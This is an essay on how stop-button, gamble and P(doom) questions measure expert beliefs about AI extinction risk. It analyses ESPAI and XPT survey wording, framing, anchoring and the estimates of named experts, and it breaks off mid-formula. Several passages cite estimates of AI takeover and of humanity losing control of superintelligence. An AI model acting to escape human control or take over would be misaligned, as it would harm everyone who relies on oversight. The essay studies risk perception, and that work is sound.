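# Forced-choice hypotheticals as evidence of what experts believe about AI risk

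## What are these questions, and what could an answer be evidence of?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future. Others in the field think this very unlikely. There are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, so journalists, policymakers and survey researchers ask experts what they believe. They often ask very short questions, such as "Would you press a button that stops AI?", "Would you accept a gamble between utopia and extinction?" or "What is your probability of doom?"

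Questions like these are *forced-choice hypotheticals*, which concern an imagined situation and allow only a few set answers, or a single number, with no room for conditions. The answers are easy to report, but it is much less clear what they reveal about the respondent's beliefs.

### Three forms

A *stop-button question* asks whether someone would press an imagined button that halts or pauses AI development. Steven Bartlett put one to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a standard AI textbook, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO. Bartlett's button would stop all progress in AI "right now and forever". Russell first said that perhaps he would press it, if the only alternative was to careen into an uncontrollable future.

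A *gamble question* asks whether someone would accept a stated chance of catastrophe for a stated benefit. Such questions are often called "trolley-style", after the philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from one group of people towards another. On the website *should we build asi* (artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human), visitors imagine a global vote. If the majority votes yes, there is a 90% chance of a world without disease in which everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance that every human being dies. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives an everyday example in Häggström (2025). A taxi driver, held up by a rising bridge, proposes to jump the gap with the passenger's family in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline,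 and then considers the decision of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on whether to release the model GPT-5.

In the third form, the speaker gives a *P(doom)*, their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The exact event varies by speaker. The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series in which the research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity, or strip it of power in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. Of the 2,778 participants in the 2023 round, 1,321 answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

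People like these forms because they are short, which matters when a survey has thousands of participants and dozens of topics, and because the answers are easier to compare than ordinary speech. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects what well-known figures have said in interviews. In it, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind describes himself as "in the middle" on existential risk, while Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, mentions a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years. We can't tell from these statements which of them is more worried, but we could at least rank them if both had given a number.

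How far to trust the ranking is a separate question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted ESPAI question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% bin, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. But the audience was self-selected, the question had an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", respondents picked from bins instead of typing a number, and more than two years of rapid progress separated the surveys. We therefore don't know how much of the tenfold gap reflects a difference in belief.

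These questions are hard to evade. When Russell answered the button question by saying that AI should develop as a set of tools and not as a replacement for people, Bartlett brought the conversation back to the button.

### What goes into an answer

The questioner usually wants to learn the respondent's *credence* in catastrophe. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, between 0 and 1, whether or not they state it. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a catastrophe considers it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Credence affects the answers, but so do at least four other things.

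An answer depends partly on the expert's values, including how bad they think extinction would be and how good success would be. Bartlett asked Russell whether all the benefits of AI would be worth even a 1% chance of extinction, and Russell said he would argue that they were not. Someone with those values has reason to press the button whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, so the press alone doesn't show which estimate they hold. The same problem arose in ESPAI, where Grace and colleagues asked a softer question about how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved. For the spread of false information, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme". The researchers acknowledge that a scenario may have earned its rating by being likely, disastrous, or both, and that their results don't show which.

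An expert's answer also depends on what they believe the imagined act would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a debate about pausing AI in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse. ESPAI respondents were also divided when asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, with 34.7% choosing something slower than the current speed and 38.4% something faster. Yet 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If the groups answering the two questions were alike, at least 23% of researchers saw a chance of 5% or more and still did not prefer a slowdown.

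Russell's answers show the effect within one person. Offered a button that would stop progress for fifty years, he said yes. For a button that would stop it forever, he said "Not yet", adding that he might answer differently in a year. When Bartlett removed the chance to decide later, Russell said he would probably press. His credence in catastrophe is unlikely to have changed much in those few minutes. The scenarios differed in what pressing would sacrifice and what waiting was worth, and both matter to anyone who presses only when they expect a better result from it. The forum post *polls on de accelerating ai* partly avoids this problem by splitting "stop" into separate options, including a pause by one country, a shutdown lasting decades, and never building human-level AI.

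An answer also depends on how the respondent reads the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two questions look nearly equivalent, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One of their guesses is that people took the second question to be about businesses actually adopting the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. Respondents to gamble questions may also answer a different question from the one asked. If Anyone Builds It's *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* objects to staking everyone's lives on superintelligence "when many other options exist". A voter who agrees may vote no in the imagined referendum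 because cures could arrive by some safer route, even though the terms of the vote don't mention one.

The last ingredient is the wish to be seen a certain way, perhaps as sober, or as brave enough to voice an alarming view. When a respondent chooses an answer for its effect on others rather than to report a belief, this becomes *strategic answering*. It can be hard to spot. Hinton prefaced his 10% with "If I were advising governments, I would say", so the figure could be his credence or what he thinks governments should hear. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger backed a resignation post by a colleague, Jacob Coxon, and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Some people took this for marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

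It is not obvious whether such pressures raise or lower the estimates. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, a forum post about one survey, considered whether people give lower estimates under their own names than anonymously. The commenter objected that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced notably lower estimates than the new one. This is weak evidence either way, since different people answered each survey.

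A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question rather than by what it asks about. Grace and colleagues found a large one in their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year reached even odds at 17 years, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability reached them at 34. Russell's switch between the fifty-year button and the permanent one is not a framing effect, because pressing each button is a different act and a reasonable person can treat them differently. The gap between tasks and occupations is a borderline case, since it is a framing effect only to the extent that the two descriptions refer to the same event.

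*Construct validity* is the degree to which a question measures what its users say it measures. It depends on how the answers are used as much as on how the question is worded. A stop-button question might be a good measure of whether a researcher would support a halt on exactly those terms, but a poor measure of how likely that researcher thinks extinction is. Many of the problems with these questions start when someone asks about support for a halt and reports the answer as a belief about extinction.

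### How much an answer should change an observer's mind

An answer can be evidence of a belief without proving it. The standard measure of the strength of that evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that someone who holds the belief would give the answer, divided by the probability that someone who lacks the belief would give it. A ratio of 1 means the answer is not evidence either way, since both kinds of people are equally likely to give it. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence for or against the belief.

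Suppose that 40% of a group of experts hold a credence in catastrophe above 10%. Suppose also that 90% of these people would press a stop button, and that 60% of the rest would press it too, some because they think even a 1% risk intolerable, others because they worry about jobs or expect a halt to cost little. The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is bizarre. In a group of one hundred:

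| | Would press | Would not press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence above 10% | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Credence of 10% or less | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Seventy-two people would press, and half of them hold a credence above 10%. An observer who learns that a particular expert would press should therefore raise the probability that this expert belongs to the more worried group only from 40% to 50%. The likelihood ratio, 0.9 divided by 0.6, gives the same result. It equals 1.5, and multiplying the prior odds of 40 to 60 by 1.5 gives even odds.

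The headline "72% of experts would stop AI" would be accurate for this group, but readers would be wrong to infer that 72% of them see a risk above one in ten. The actual share is 40%.

A refusal to press is more informative here than a press. Only 4 of the 28 people who would not press are in the worried group, so a "no" lowers the chance that someone is in that group from 40% to about 14%. This asymmetry depends on the particular numbers. A "no" would be much less informative in a group where many worried experts thought a halt would backfire, as some in the pause debate did.

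By the same arithmetic, a better question would have to separate the worried experts from the others more sharply. Suppose the group is asked outright for a probability, and 90% of the worried experts state a figure above 10%, while only 15% of the others do, through carelessness or for effect. The ratio is then 6, and a figure above 10% raises the chance that an expert is worried from 40% to 80%. If framing or strategic answering pushed the 15% to 60%, the stated number would be no better as evidence than the button.

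Asking nearly the same question twice also doesn't help much. If answers to a second stop-button question were independent of answers to the first within each group, another "yes" would multiply the odds by 1.5 again and bring the chance to 60%. But someone who pressed the first button out of worry about jobs will press the second for the same reason, so their second "yes" adds almost no evidence.

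### Cutting through hedging, or manufacturing an opinion

People who study or use these questions start from two quite different views of them.

One argument for forced-choice questions is that they make it harder for experts to hedge. Experts can always say that it depends, and an answer with enough conditions can never turn out wrong. But they also choose where to work and which policies to support, and those choices commit them to some view of the risk. Bartlett told Russell that he liked the button question because "it forces you to go into probabilities". This arguably worked with Russell. When pressed, he moved from a general account of how AI ought to develop to a definite leaning, which he explained by the difficulty of getting the United States to regulate AI for safety.

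The rival view is that some respondents form an opinion only because they are asked for one. A respondent who has never thought about extinction will still type a number if the form requires it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so such respondents may not be rare. Russell has a different objection, which applies even to people who have thought about extinction at length. He told Bartlett that P(doom) makes sense for aliens in a bar who look down at the Earth and bet on whether humans will destroy themselves, but that humans are "not just betting", because what they do affects the outcome. If he is right, a single number combines the speaker's view of the technology with a guess about how people will respond to it, and the speaker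 may never have worked out that guess before being asked.

Either side could cite the Russell interview as support. One could say that his three answers are consistent, that each fits the terms he was offered, and that together they describe his position more exactly than any speech would. The other could say that "I'd probably press it" is what a thoughtful person says once the interviewer has ruled out every alternative. But the two views predict different things. If experts have a settled credence before the interview, rewording a question without changing its meaning should barely change their answers, and what they say should fit what they do. If they form the credence on the spot, their answers should vary with the wording, the response scale and whichever example the questioner mentioned first.

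## What does an expert mean by a single probability of doom?

Rewording a question can show whether a belief is settled, but only if both wordings are about the same event. With P(doom) they often aren't, because people use "doom" for outcomes of very different severity, set different deadlines, and sometimes assume that superintelligence will exist. Two experts with the same beliefs about AI could therefore truthfully give very different probabilities.

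### Which outcome, by when, and on what conditions

The narrowest meaning of doom is human extinction. A wider meaning adds permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the still wider category of existential risk, which also includes any future where humans survive but can never escape a drastically worse state of affairs. Some speakers mean only that things go very badly.

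The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, published several estimates in *My views on "doom"* (2023), and any of three could be called his P(doom). He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, counting deaths up to three centuries later. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction. Shlegeris would therefore look about four times as worried on a list of takeover estimates as on a list of extinction estimates.

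An expert's probability of doom depends on the deadline. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers about existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10% for a catastrophe at any time and 5% for one within fifty years. There is no general way to convert a probability for one deadline into a probability for another. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade would grow to about 65% over a century. But many experts expect the danger to peak around the time superintelligence arrives, and someone who expects it soon might say 10% for the decade and 11% for the century.

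Then there is the question of whether the speaker assumes that the dangerous technology gets built. Growiec and Prettner separate p(doom), which they say typically refers to extinction this century, from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction following the arrival of transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people). The vertical bar means "given". The two are related by a standard identity:

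P(doom) = P(TAI) × P(doom | TAI) + P(no TAI) × P(doom | no TAI)

Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. If the risk without transformative AI is negligible, they can give their probability of doom as 15% overall or 50% conditional on its arrival. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. Lists of P(doom) values put his figure next to others that carry no such condition.

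The last condition is what people do about the danger. In September 2026, as Axios reported, Christiano wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if it is built "without more robust alignment". "Expect" suggests a probability above one half, more than twice the 22% he gave for a takeover in 2023. He may have become more worried, but the two estimates are compatible even if he hasn't, because the earlier one allowed for the possibility that researchers would solve the problem in time. Russell objected to mixing technology and human response in this way. When an estimate includes both, experts who expect their warnings to work should give lower numbers.

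### Five experts' numbers

Geoffrey Hinton's figure has stayed between 10% and 20% for years, but the event he attaches it to has varied. Milmo (2024), in *AI 'godfather' shortens odds on tech wiping out humanity within decades*, reported that Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years, having previously given 10% to a "catastrophic outcome". If Hinton chose those words carefully, his view changed more than the figures suggest, because extinction is the narrower event. But he has also given a 10% chance of extinction, so he may not distinguish the two. According to NDTV, when the BBC interviewer asked whether his view had changed, Hinton's answer began "Not really".

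Hinton then moved the deadline. In a BBC interview in September 2026, covered by the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026), he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. He said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A 10% risk spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, and over ten years it is about 1.05%, so the annual risk can triple while the estimate stays at 10%. A month later he was back to 10% to 20% over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

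Hinton has given two numbers at once. In June 2024 he told an audience at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10% to 20% because other experts disagree. Adjusting like this is reasonable, but it makes his public number partly a report of other people's opinions, so anyone who averages it with those people's estimates counts their opinions twice.

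Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His colleague Evan Hubinger gave a more specific figure of over 10%, which covers only extinction within a decade. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

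Two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, are at the extremes. In April 2024 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01% and called it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Yampolskiy has given figures from 99.9% to 99.999999%. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy first asked for the time frame, and Fridman suggested a hundred years.

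| Expert and date | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | None stated |
| Hinton, September 2026 | About 10% | Extinction | Perhaps 10 years or less | None stated |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Death of all humans | 10 years | None stated |
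| LeCun, April 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | None stated |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9% or more | Destruction of civilisation | 100 years | Superintelligence exists |

Hinton's September 2026 figure and Hubinger's are close to comparable, since both concern extinction within about a decade. Amodei's figure isn't comparable to Hubinger's, because extinction is only one way for things to go really badly. Amodei's 25% is compatible with any estimate from near zero to 25% for extinction within ten years, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two is more worried. Yampolskiy's number also doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is overall, because he argues against building superintelligence at all and could hope that people will listen.

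LeCun and Yampolskiy, though, do disagree about the risk itself. Suppose LeCun gave superintelligence only a one in a hundred chance of ever arriving, which is far more sceptical than anything he has said. His 0.01% would then mean a risk of at most 1% if it arrives, against Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Different definitions can explain a factor of two or ten, and sometimes a hundred, but not the gap between 0.01% and 99.9%.

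### Three questions in one survey

A survey can at least use the same wording for everyone. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it would not especially attract people with strong views about AI risk. To keep the survey short, they gave each participant a random subset of the questions.

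Grace and colleagues worded the extinction question in three ways and randomly assigned each respondent to see one version. The groups should therefore differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the cause. The last column of the results below gives the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list.

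| Probability of human extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe, caused by: | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23% | 5% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 26% | 10% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2% | 5% | 19.9 points |

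The second row is strange. If people lose control of an advanced AI and this leads to extinction, then AI advances have led to extinction, so the first wording covers every case the second does. It also covers other cases, such as extinction in a war fought with AI-designed weapons that people controlled throughout. The first outcome therefore can't be less probable than the second, yet its median estimate is half as large. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups' medians are inconsistent with each other.

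The 3.2-point difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the size and spread of the groups, its standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 round of the survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for the same two questions, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

Rounding explains part of the gap between the medians. People usually answer a question like this with a round number such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, so the median sits on one of these values and then jumps to the next. In a group of 101 where 51 people say 5% or less and 50 say 10% or more, the median is 5%, but if one person moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. Across the three wordings, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave 10% or more. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control question, because it was the only one with a median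 of 10%. The doubling therefore exaggerates a modest difference. Rounding doesn't explain why the means also differ, or why they differ in the impossible direction.

There are two better explanations for the higher estimates on the narrower question. One is that a specific route to disaster is easier to imagine than "AI advances", and people tend to judge an event likelier when its description supplies a story. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people will even rate a detailed scenario as more probable than a broader one that contains it. The other is that respondents misread the question. It asked "What probability do you put on human inability to control future advanced AI systems ..." extinction, and it is easy to take the inability as given and estimate only the chance that it causes extinction. That is a conditional probability, which would usually be higher. Some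 respondents may also have thought that being unable to control advanced AI already amounts to disempowerment. The misreading seems at least as plausible as the vivid story, but the survey has no data that would separate the two.

A hundred-year limit should lower the estimate, but in the third row the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by less than two points, a difference that could be due to chance. AI researchers may think nearly all the risk falls within the century, or they may have hardly noticed the limit. In the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, the same people estimated the risk with and without a deadline, and the deadline halved the median. That deadline was shorter, which may explain part of the drop, but seeing both versions probably also reminded people that their answers should differ.

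These answers date from autumn 2023, and the field has changed so much since then that it would be unwise to quote the 5% as what AI researchers believe now. The same survey's combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in less than three years.

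### People who work on the risk

Surveys of professional AI risk researchers produce higher numbers. In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar places, and received 44 responses. Bensinger worked at MIRI, whose founder thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Bensinger asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future's overall value "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

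These figures are about lost value, and the future could lose most of its value without anyone dying. A comfortable world in which machines make every important decision forever might count as such a loss. Bensinger used "drastically less" to mean less by a large fraction of the possible value. One reader had wondered whether it meant a large absolute amount, which could still be a tiny fraction if humanity might otherwise settle the galaxies.

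The answers also varied by employer. On the second question, the mean answer was 80% among MIRI staff and about 21% among OpenAI staff. Excluding MIRI staff and respondents who named no employer lowered the overall mean from 40% to 28%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed a broader set of organisations in the same year and found a median of 10%, although their definition covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents.

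In February 2026 the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

This outcome is close to the one in the third ESPAI question, where the median was 5%. Unlike in other comparisons, then, a difference in definitions is not the obvious explanation for the gap. Progress since 2023 may explain some of it, but selection surely explains a lot, because people who think the risk is small seldom build a career on it and are unlikely to be invited. One attendee objected that the organisers had drawn on a single cluster of like-minded people, who represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

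Even in this group, people disagreed about what they were estimating. One respondent didn't count futures in which human preferences still have a major influence after today's humans are gone. Another put extinction below 10% and disempowerment well above it, adding that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. The question also didn't mention AI, and at least one respondent took it literally, putting most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

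### What one figure leaves out

Even when an expert has fixed the outcome, the deadline and the conditions, an answer of 10% doesn't show how firmly they hold it. One expert might have studied the problem for years and be confident that the risk is about 10%. Another might think there is a 90% chance that the optimists are right and the risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 90%. The second expert's overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 9.9%.

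They would give the same answer in a survey and accept the same bets, but they would react very differently to news. An incident might be five times as likely if the pessimists are right as if the optimists are. It would move the second person's odds on the pessimists from 1:9 to 5:9 and raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to about 33%. The first person, who never took either camp's model seriously, would have no reason to change their estimate. A policymaker deciding whether to wait for more evidence would want to know which of these views an expert holds.

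Most experts who give a probability of doom are probably making a rough guess. Axios says that a 10% P(doom) inside a laboratory may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. In the same BBC interview in which he endorsed 10%, Hinton said that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, and *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) also reports him as saying that experts are guessing at the odds. Christiano admitted that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another without having learned anything new. Others give ranges, such as the 10% to 90% that Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave in July 2023. That range is hard to average with other estimates, but it shows fairly clearly how little he claimed to know.

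People can also give a single number to express ignorance. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied why people so often give 50% as a probability. They found that many who do are using "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea, rather than that the event is as likely as a coin landing heads. A survey records 0.5 in both cases. For a rare event, this greatly inflates the average. If ninety people believe the risk is 1% and ten answer 50% because they don't know, the mean is 5.9%.

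The median answer from the Harvard audience described earlier fell in the 40–60% bin, and some of those people may have chosen it to mean "I don't know". AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less prone to this. They may instead use 10% to mean "I can't rule it out and it would be terrible", but no study has tested this the way Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin tested 50%.

### Whether to give a number at all

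In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number has no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Hinton thereby concedes much of Huang's point, since he could have conveyed seriousness just as easily with 5% or 30%.

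The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on single probabilities of doom in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases, as a car insurer does, or by calculating from a well-tested theory. Neither method works for extinction by AI, because it has never happened and no theory yields its frequency, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. A good record can be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on ordinary questions reveals little about skill with very unlikely events. To distinguish a forecaster who rightly says 0.01% from one who wrongly says 1%, an observer would need hundreds of comparable events, and there are none.

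The spread of opinion gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero. Most of those people must be badly wrong, and it isn't obvious which. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that nobody can examine a forecaster's intuition.

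The usual reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a number. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk, at a cost equal to 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the rule is worth having if the risk is above 2%. A government that rejects the rule because the danger is too speculative is acting as though the risk were below 2%. Stating a number would at least let critics see that judgment and dispute it.

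Growiec and Prettner model a planner who weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction. They find that heavy spending on safety is justified even when that chance is low, across a wide range of assumptions. If the best policy is the same at 1% and at 20%, it matters little for policy which expert's estimate is right. This argument covers only estimates within that range, and LeCun's 0.01% is a hundredth of its lower end.

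The reply also doesn't show that a government that rejects the rule must put the risk below 2%. The government might doubt that the rule would work, or think the state has no right to impose such burdens without better evidence. The same problem arises when inferring a probability from a stop-button answer. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore decline to give a number without secretly holding a low one. But they can't show that the risk is small, so their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) favours measures that would be useful under many different views of the risk.

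## How far does the number move when the wording or the scale changes?

People who agree to give a number may still not have a definite one in mind. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked members of the public how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 20 the first time and about 1 in 15 million the second time, when the answer format was different.

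### The odds experiment

In the first survey, 912 college graduates answered in percentages. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers looked reasonable, and the 5% fell between the tournament's medians for experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives those medians for extinction from any cause as 6% among domain experts and 1% among *superforecasters*, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions.

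The researchers then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They also asked respondents to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, 750,000 times lower than the same group's earlier answer, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower.

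Either change could have caused the drop. The examples about lightning and presidents included several very small numbers, which could have lowered people's estimates through *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number a person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

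The odds format could have lowered the answers even without examples, because people round, and the format determines which round numbers come to mind easily. On a percentage scale, the obvious way to express "very unlikely" is 1%, and hardly anyone would think to type 0.0000067% for one in 15 million. In the 1-in-X format, a thousand, a million and a billion are all natural answers. Respondents had also had time to reconsider, which may have separately affected their answers.

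To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the examples and the format independently. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed a similar test, in which one group would see the rare events as percentages and another would see odds only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five.

Some evidence suggests that the examples mattered. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up survey in which the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest one left. Karger thinks these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may just mean that the risk is very low.

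If respondents only mean that extinction is very unlikely, they are treating the list as a ranking and picking the lowest option. The same vague belief could then be recorded as 1% or 5% in one survey and as one in many millions in another. Neither figure would be a credence that the respondent held before the survey.

Examples can also teach people how to use a scale, so they did not necessarily corrupt a good estimate. In the same interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and Rodriguez raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because Rodriguez had some idea how stings compare with lightning. Comparing extinction by AI with lightning is much harder, so the same example may only give people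 a number to stay close to.

Many people seem to need help with the scale. Karger recalls a podcast on which a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI causes human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and would err on the side of lower risk. When asked whether that meant zero, she said it was perhaps 15%.

The answers in odds are not credible as considered estimates either. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million. The median respondent's figure for extinction from any cause, including asteroids, is one-fifteenth of that. People who had thought about asteroids, let alone nuclear war, would be unlikely to give such a low figure.

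### Two outcomes or five

The number of outcomes a question lists also affects the answer, as Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003. This effect is now known as *partition dependence*. People who know little about a subject tend to start by dividing the probability evenly among the outcomes in front of them, and then adjust too little. Fox and Rottenstreich asked one group how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't). They asked another group how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The first group gave higher probabilities for the same event.

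By the same reasoning, a respondent who has no idea whether AI will cause extinction leans towards 50% when the only outcomes are extinction and no extinction, and towards 20% for each outcome when there are five.

ESPAI allows a rough test. Grace and colleagues asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant was also supposed to answer one of the three direct extinction questions described earlier, so the two formats went to essentially the same people.

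On the five-outcome question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, while the means on the direct questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%. The five-outcome figure should have been higher, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and possibly other disasters, and because the question is conditional on very powerful machines arriving, whereas the direct questions include the possibility that they never do.

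A simple model shows how strong the pull of an even split would have to be. Let *n* be the number of outcomes and *w* the weight that a respondent gives to the even split:

Stated probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × considered belief

With a considered belief of 5.5% and a weight of 0.24 on an even split between the outcomes, the model gives a stated probability of 16.2% for two outcomes and 9% for five. These match the actual means for the most widely used direct question and the five-outcome question, respectively. A model with two adjustable numbers can always fit two averages, so the match doesn't confirm the model. But it does show that the whole gap would appear if AI researchers gave the even split only about a quarter of the weight.

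*Support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers another explanation. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how much evidence for it comes to mind, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

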